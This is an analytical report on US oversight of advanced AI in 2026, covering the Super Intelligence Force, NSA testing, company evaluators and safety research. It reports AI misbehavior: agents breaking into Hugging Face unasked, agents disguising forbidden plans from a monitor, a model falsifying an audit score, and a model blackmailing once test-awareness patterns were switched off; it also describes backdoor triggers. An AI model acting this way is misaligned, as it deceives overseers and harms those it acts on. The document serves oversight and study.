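On 4 October, four months after the order, Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a much broader job as head of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force was set up to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. He had been intelligence chief only since the summer and had no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

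Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, takes part from outside government, as does David Sacks, who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton. These names come from a charter that Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes from other media reports. The Force met for the first time on 15 October and divided up its work, which Clayton described the next day in an interview summarized in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

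- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads a committee on reporting and response. It is to work out how companies should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
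- Sacks leads a study of the risks.
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director oversee a voluntary accord on internal and outside reviews that the heads of several AI companies signed in late September.

If the Force's 120 days began at its first meeting, its report is due around 12 February 2027. The report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

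Although the intelligence chief leads the Force, it has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, and no intelligence official runs any of its three committees. Easterly wanted the companies' technical leaders to take part in her council every week for as long as the danger lasted, whereas the Force is a temporary group of senior officials who talk to the companies but don't include them as members. Like her council, the Force has a direct line to the White House and an interest in incidents that companies might prefer to keep quiet.

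The Force can't yet make companies report those incidents. It told them to do so and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But the Force is supposed to study whether companies should have a legal duty to report, and its charter directs it to strengthen the government's response under agencies' existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the plan lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

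In November the Justice Department added its own task force, which will work with Clayton to stop foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This work suits a security agency, but it deals with people who attack or misuse AI and would do little about a model that misbehaves on its own.

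Nearly six weeks after the Force's first meeting, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, still saw no mechanism for bringing together the right people on AI danger. They said they had spoken to hundreds of people who build or regulate AI and found wide agreement about the dangers and how to guard against the worst of them. Their column is an opinion piece calling for urgent action, not a neutral assessment of the Force. But if many of these insiders had thought the Force was bringing the right people together, VandeHei and Allen would probably have heard so.

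### Secret findings

The Federation of American Scientists criticized the June order on the usual grounds that when tests are secret, outsiders with the right technical expertise cannot catch errors. It also noted that there are no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can tell whether the government has picked suitable partners.

Developers may see the results of the NSA's tests and could object to a bad one, but they have much more reason to dispute a finding that their model is dangerous than a finding that it is safe. They would therefore be unlikely to complain if the tests were too easy.

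Defenders of secrecy reasonably reply that a developer who knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and that a published threshold would show hostile states which abilities worry the United States most. The Federation therefore suggests a compromise in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers (private bodies that do long-term research for the government) to check the evaluation standards. NIST, working with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners.

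This could well catch technical errors. It would help voters and members of Congress less, because they would still have to take the government's word about the models, and they have had less information since CAISI stopped publishing. Although Zelikow and colleagues emphasize classified work, they think evaluators should explain their judgements in terms that citizens and their representatives can understand. They also think democratic government, not the evaluators, should weigh a model's risks against its benefits, which is hard to do if only the benefits are public.

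### Surveillance

Looking for AI misuse partly involves examining what people type into chatbots. Many users tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a colleague, and some would be alarmed to learn that the NSA was involved.

The June order does not give the NSA those records, and the agency can test a model without seeing customers' conversations. However, the conditions on access mainly protect developers' property and secrets, and the order never mentions users' privacy. Zelikow and colleagues expect that researchers working on countermeasures may need to combine commercial models with classified data, law enforcement information and data from government systems. Some of that information would presumably be about ordinary people.

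The NSA's history makes it harder to rely on good intentions. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The agency relied on a reading of the law that a secret court had accepted and the public had never seen. A federal appeals court later ruled that the law did not authorize the programme.

Supporters of the agencies can reply that a civilian body investigating misuse would want the same records, and that intelligence agencies at least have courts and congressional committees assigned to oversee them. The Force's report is also supposed to cover civil liberties. A better safeguard would be a law that let an agency test any model but required a court order to see what a particular customer had asked it. Companies would continue to keep the records.

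### Winning the race

The Force is meant to find out how dangerous AI is, but the first task Trump's announcement gave it was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". In an interview reported in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that when a reporter asked Trump about human extinction in September, he replied that his concern was what would happen if the United States didn't win.

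Sanger and Volz contrast Washington's response with the Cold War, when the government created institutions such as the Atomic Energy Commission to control nuclear technology. But that commission had a conflict similar to the Force's, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 after critics argued that it could not do both jobs properly.

CAISI has the same conflict as the intelligence agencies, because it answers to the same president and its name has included "Innovation" since 2025. Clayton's reason for rejecting a pause is partly a factual claim about what other countries would do, which the intelligence agencies are well placed to check.

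American intelligence chiefs are supposed to tell policymakers what is happening and let them decide what to do, but Clayton now both leads the analysts and coordinates the policy. An analyst who concluded that China was slowing down, or would agree to a pause, would have to report this to a director who has argued in public that pausing is a bad strategy. CAISI doesn't have this problem, and Easterly's plan avoids it by having the council write the assessment and a White House official act on it.

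Leicht has almost the opposite worry in *Locked Down*, that intelligence officials tolerate so little risk that they would end up blocking access to models. Companies can usually say only that a rival would probably need time to copy a model through its public interface, and that there probably won't be many jailbreaks. An official used to guarding secrets may not find this good enough.

A security agency may be both relaxed about how fast American companies build new models and strict about who can use them. That combination would be bad for safety, because the models would keep improving while independent researchers lost the chance to examine them.

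### Cyberattacks and other dangers

The agencies' greatest expertise is in cybersecurity, which is all the June order covers. A month's notice can be very useful there, because defenders can patch a good deal of software in that time. An article in Lawfare points out that preparing for biological risks takes much longer, because it involves developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and building resilient infrastructure. A government that learns of a dangerous biological ability 30 days before release therefore learns too late to prepare.

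The procedure is even less suited to loss of control. A test of cyber abilities measures what a model can do when asked to hack, so it doesn't show whether the model would start hacking unasked, as happened at Hugging Face. The access period also ends with a planned release, but OpenAI's agents caused damage while the company was still testing them. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use would never reach the step of offering the government access.

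After the Hugging Face break-in, CNAS set out four priorities for policymakers: progress in alignment science, better management of risks inside the companies, more information from those companies, and a stronger CAISI. The list did not include classified cyber testing.

One reply is that the break-in was a cyberattack, whatever caused it, and that the NSA and CISA know more about stopping cyberattacks than anyone in the Commerce Department. This seems right for responding to an incident but is less convincing for preventing one, because catching hackers takes different skills from finding out why a model disobeys its instructions. That work requires alignment researchers with access to the model and its training.

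Supporters can also say that the Force has a wider remit than the order, since its charter includes biosecurity and the water supply as well as cybersecurity. Michael's committee could do the most about loss of control, because it is deciding what companies should report. The White House describes that job as covering "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A model that deceived its overseers during testing, without breaking into anything, would be covered only as one of the "other issues".

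## The view that companies and private evaluators should do most of the work

If a model deceives its overseers during testing, the company's own researchers are the first people who could notice. Supporters of company-led monitoring would therefore leave most of the work to the companies, have private evaluators check it, and keep the government's role small.

Hardly anyone holds this view in full. President Trump comes close, since he has said that AI firms should police themselves. The heads of the largest companies accept much of it, but several also want laws.

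### Expertise, speed and delay

AI companies employ most of the specialists, own the unreleased models and run the computers needed to test them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares itself to a large bank, which knows its own risks better than any outsider. A government doing this work alone would have to hire similar specialists at lower pay and still ask the companies for access to their models.

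Private evaluators can also start sooner than new officials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and by 15 October six people from METR had desks there. CAISI had no permanent director during those weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because METR already had a staff and had been reviewing Anthropic's work since at least the spring.

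Other supporters worry mainly about delay. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A draft of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days with each new model, but the final version allows 30. One consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026) attributed the cut to pushback from industry, including Sacks.

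An American company that waits three months for a test may lose ground to a Chinese company that doesn't. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also wants American companies to slow down enough to be safe, and thinks their lead is big enough to allow it.

Sacks's objection applies no matter who runs the tests, so it is a weak reason to prefer private evaluators. Private evaluators as thorough as a government tester might take just as long. The objection is strongest against long reviews with no fixed end, and much weaker against tests that run alongside the company's own.

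### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Amodei. They agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and that each company should have four layers of control:

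- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
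- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

On paper this covers dangers that the June order does not, including biological threats, models that misbehave on their own, and risks that arise while a model is still in training. A company that kept these promises would have had to watch for something like the Hugging Face break-in.

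But nobody can make a company keep its commitments under the Accord, which creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to show them to the government or the public.

The promise of an outside auditor is also vague. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks, and still say it had kept its promise. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would probably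 gain from stricter rules, but readers can confirm these omissions in the Accord's text.

The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards themselves. This carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to behave can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI wants the government to give developers legal certainty that they can work together on safety, so self-policing may need some help from Congress.

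Zuckerberg wrote that the Accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. It probably should give them slightly more, because a company that has publicly promised an outside assessment will find it awkward not to get one. However, the public will have trouble telling a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

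Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the Accord asks. Amodei pledged in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

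Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the most detailed arrangement. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture from them. It can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

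Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

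Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. This is understandable, but the architecture can matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would need to know that to judge whether the company's monitoring still worked. Anthropic says it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it, so METR has to rely on the company to recognise when they do.

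Six evaluators also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six evaluators would spend most of their time just keeping up. A more basic problem with the bank comparison, which Anthropic admits is imperfect, is that bank examiners work for the regulator and a bank can't ask them to leave.

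In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the pledges an excellent commitment but thinks the companies have fallen short of full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to hide. The negotiations support his view. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies were also discussing whether their own employees should watch the evaluators work.

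Both companies dispute parts of this account. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. METR's terms, announced ten days after the date those sources gave, were much better than the terms the sources described, perhaps because evaluators had publicly pressed for better ones. More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

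### Two investigations by private evaluators

METR had already shown that a private evaluator could find serious faults in a company's reasoning. In spring 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests for the results to rule out much, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

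The survey's main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, after individually contacting five who had first answered differently. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible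 report of it automating a dangerous field.

This is good work, and Anthropic let METR publish it without redactions even though the company had the right to veto it. Anthropic also seems to have been willing to correct its report. But METR needed more than seven weeks, from receiving the private documents on 6 March to finishing on 27 April, to review one section of one report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

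A harder case came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They found gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done, and received a more complete set only on the last visit.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. The two organizations also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had kept everything else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got.

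More worryingly, they also disclosed that their concern about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident had affected what they chose to write, edit and redact. OpenAI didn't have to threaten them for this to happen. Air accident investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board don't have this worry, because an airline can't keep them out of the next investigation.

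The two nonprofits deserve credit for acknowledging this pressure. A commercial auditor that wanted its contract renewed would face the same pressure and might not disclose it.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an evaluator would lose money by finding a problem. But evaluators still need the company to give them access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

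Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Large consultancies help businesses adopt AI, so they may have other dealings with the companies whose models they examine. Desai wants evaluators to disclose such relationships before they start, and to submit to independent checks on the quality of their work.

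Financial auditing shows what can happen without such rules and how to improve matters. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from it as a consultant, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and created a public board to oversee auditors, so companies still choose and pay their auditors but don't set the rules.

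Defenders of private evaluation can fairly say that AI is at an earlier stage and that standards will follow. California has already passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. If a public body sets the standards, though, the government will still need officials who know enough about AI to recognise a bad audit, although private evaluators would reduce how many it needs.

### When safety costs money

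Companies have sometimes acted against their commercial interests. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and only in June added another 150 organizations, according to Fortune (2026). It could presumably have made more money by selling the model to everyone. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead at many points. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

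A promise to stop development is the hardest one for a company to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company must add as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

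There is a serious argument for the change. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful company carried on, that company might develop the same dangerous technology, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry's behavior. But the exception weakens the promise when people need it most, because it applies when the race is close and a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would realise this in time. METR's evaluators could help by publishing their own view of the danger, but they can't make the company act on it.

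A law binding every developer would weaken the reason for the exception, at least among American companies. Amodei now wants such a law. His November proposal includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

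### What the companies want from government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework, which gives the government a larger role than the order does. The company wrote that no one lab should decide the pace of AI alone. It also said that only the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers for sensitive tests.

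OpenAI wants CAISI to have permanent legal status, more money and faster hiring. Once CAISI is ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release, and developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded. Private firms would still do much of the checking. They would audit each large developer every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters such as security and the powerful models companies use internally.

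About a week later, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing, and OpenAI was among the companies that defended the center in talks with officials. This was partly self-interest. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal, whose report the Hindustan Times carried, that companies might worry that national security officials would judge their models risky and slow their release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model.

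Amodei went further in June. According to The Decoder, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. Private evaluators could do nearly all the technical work under this plan, but the agency would make the final decision.

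OpenAI's version is easier for companies to accept, but it has two weaknesses. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model anyway, so Congress could defeat the scheme by underfunding CAISI. The blueprint also asks companies to report serious safety incidents "involving deployed models", so an incident during internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face the following month, might not count.

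## Who does more safety work: people, money, computing power and results

Companies almost certainly publish more research on the newest AI models than American intelligence agencies do. It is harder to say how much more safety work companies do overall, because they mix safety with product development and the agencies do much of their work in secret.

In the table, a dash means only that a figure is missing, since the organization may well have published one.

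| Body | Safety staff | Yearly budget | Computing power | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | — | — | Total —; about 800 chip-hours for one study (2026) | Studies of automated research and of models' internal activity (2026); risk reports |
| OpenAI | — | — | — | Account of joint testing with CAISI and UK AISI (September 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | — | — | — | Safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
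| METR | Total —; 6 at Anthropic (October 2026) | — | — | Review of Anthropic's risk report (April 2026); Hugging Face investigation (2026) |
| UK AISI | — | Yearly —; initial £100 million (2023) | — | Model tests and alignment research |
| CAISI | — | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2024 and 2025) | — | Study of DeepSeek's models (September 2025); ordered to stop publishing (June 2026) |
| NSA AI Security Center | — | — | — | Security guidance (May 2025, May 2026) |
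| IARPA and DARPA | — | — | — | TrojAI datasets and final report (January 2026) |

### What $10 million buys

Egan and colleagues trace CAISI's funding in an appendix to their report. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center in the 2024 fiscal year and in effect did the same in 2025. A federal technology fund promised another $10 million in July 2024, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025, CAISI's parent agency had received almost 60 per cent of that $10 million and had already repaid 20 per cent.

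Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year instead. This would pay for 100 employees ($34.2 million), contracts, grants, events and travel ($20 million) and computing power ($5 million). They put the cost of each employee at $342,000, a salary of $190,000 plus 80 per cent for benefits and overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 29 employees, with nothing left for computing power.

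The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. That was startup money rather than a yearly budget, but it was more than ten times what CAISI got from Congress in 2024.

The National Intelligence Program, the main budget for American intelligence agencies, received $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, more than 7,000 times CAISI's share. It pays for satellites, informants and many analysts, so the total doesn't show how much the agencies spend on AI risk. But a tenth of one per cent of it would cover the whole budget that Egan and colleagues want for CAISI, with $17 million left over, so if the agencies do little AI safety research, the size of their budget is not the reason.

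Company safety spending is the hardest part of the comparison. Egan and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would together invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025. Most of this had nothing to do with safety, but if the four had spent just 0.01% of $320 billion on safety research, it would have come to $32 million, three times CAISI's budget.

### Using AI agents for alignment research

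Two of Anthropic's 2026 studies give a better idea of what the companies' safety researchers do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was on its fellowship program and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to train out of small open-weight models:

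- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

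1. The agent chooses a training method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
2. Another copy of Claude reads the code and rejects banned shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on a single chip.
4. A separate program tests the trained model and rejects it if its general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions has clearly got worse.
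5. The result goes to a shared forum, where the other agents can borrow the method.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which for four tests is the fourth root of the scores multiplied together. A method that scored 0.5 on three tests and 0 on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 0.375 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the easy tests and ignoring a hard one.

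The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

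The comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try again, and the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. Being unable to revise also hurt the humans' scores, because an idea that failed to improve one test scored zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

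Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 each for an eight-hour day.

A monitor flagged the agents for cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the monitor that confirmed the cheating was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to hide could do more damage.

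Three months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues had argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even honest AI agents could produce convincing safety research with serious mistakes that neither humans nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing they had made it safe. The risk is greatest for vague questions with answers that are hard to check, such as whether an entire argument for a model's safety is sound. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this risk by choosing faults that already had tests, so their success is weak evidence about faults nobody can yet measure. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, has served as chief scientist of UK AISI, so government researchers contribute to this field too.

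Much of the experiment could be done outside a company, because the small models are open-weight and Chen and colleagues published their code. If every attempt used its full half hour, the training took about 800 hours on one chip. Renting a chip for that long costs a few thousand dollars, so CAISI could afford to repeat the training.

CAISI could not repeat Chen and colleagues' last experiment without Anthropic's permission. The experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 per cent on a behavioral audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 had been working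 on, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace all of Anthropic's alignment training.

### Looking inside the model

The other Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, depends even more on access. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer holds a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know which of these numbers stood for ideas the model could put into words but hadn't.

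They measured how a tiny change in the numbers at one layer would alter the numbers at the last layer, which determine the model's next word. They then averaged the effect over later positions in the text and over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in final numbers ÷ change in numbers at this layer)

J is a large table of such effects, which mathematicians call a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens. The method multiplies a layer's numbers by J and uses the model's own vocabulary to convert the result into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to produce at some point. The averaging separates a general inclination to use a word from an inclination specific to one sentence.

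A list of words could be a by-product that plays no part in the model's answers. To rule this out, the researchers changed the numbers directly. One test in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

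They also removed the most active of these patterns. The model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero.

The most important result for safety came from a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. It sometimes threatened blackmail when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to being tested.

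A tester who could see only the model's replies would have given it a perfect record. This is a strong argument for letting outside evaluators, government or private, examine a model's internal activity.

The method mainly finds ideas that a single vocabulary item can express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. People also have to interpret the words it finds. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a pre-release audit, the pattern for "realistic" was active, and Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an aim to make the false data look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but the word could mean other things.

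Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. According to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study. Their comments are useful, but they aren't an independent check because Anthropic chose the reviewers. Anthropic's release of the code helps more because other researchers can try the method on open-weight models, though they still can't confirm what it found inside Claude.

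### IARPA's search for hidden triggers

American intelligence agencies have also paid for research into what goes on inside AI models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funds outside teams to work on hard technical problems. In 2019 it announced TrojAI, a program to find Trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

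IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians in photographs. An enemy could tamper with its training so that it classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. The system would pass ordinary tests, because the testers wouldn't know to include the patch.

The program worked as a series of contests. Test teams, including one from NIST, built large collections of clean and sabotaged models. Contractors such as SRI International wrote software to tell them apart, and the test teams ran it on models the contractors had never seen. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, so researchers outside the program could compete too.

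Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report. Two methods worked best:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it becomes much less reliable as models get larger.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's misbehavior to reconstruct whatever sets it off. It needs more computing power and was arguably the most successful method on larger models.

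The contractors also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. A model trained on images that show cows only in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that as easily as a planted trigger. TrojAI is therefore relevant to safety in general, because its tools can also find faults that nobody intended.

One experiment came fairly close to Anthropic's work on internal activity. Researchers trained simple detectors to recognise when a hidden trigger had taken effect in a language model, using the numbers inside the model. The detectors scored 0.935 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

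The researchers already knew the triggers and trained the detectors on examples of them, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have. In a separate experiment, they looked for an internal pattern associated with the trigger word "playfully" without training their tool on labelled examples, and the results were inconclusive.

TrojAI did far less for the large language models that now cause most concern. The intelligence program couldn't work on them until a company, Meta, released the parameters of its LLaMA models in February 2023. It left out models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible triggers are too numerous and subtle for the older detection methods. They also say nobody can yet remove a Trojan and be certain the model is clean.

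The difference from Anthropic's research is smaller than it first appears, because most of Chen and colleagues' experiments also used models with two to seven billion parameters. But they later tested open-weight models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and then an unfinished version of Claude.

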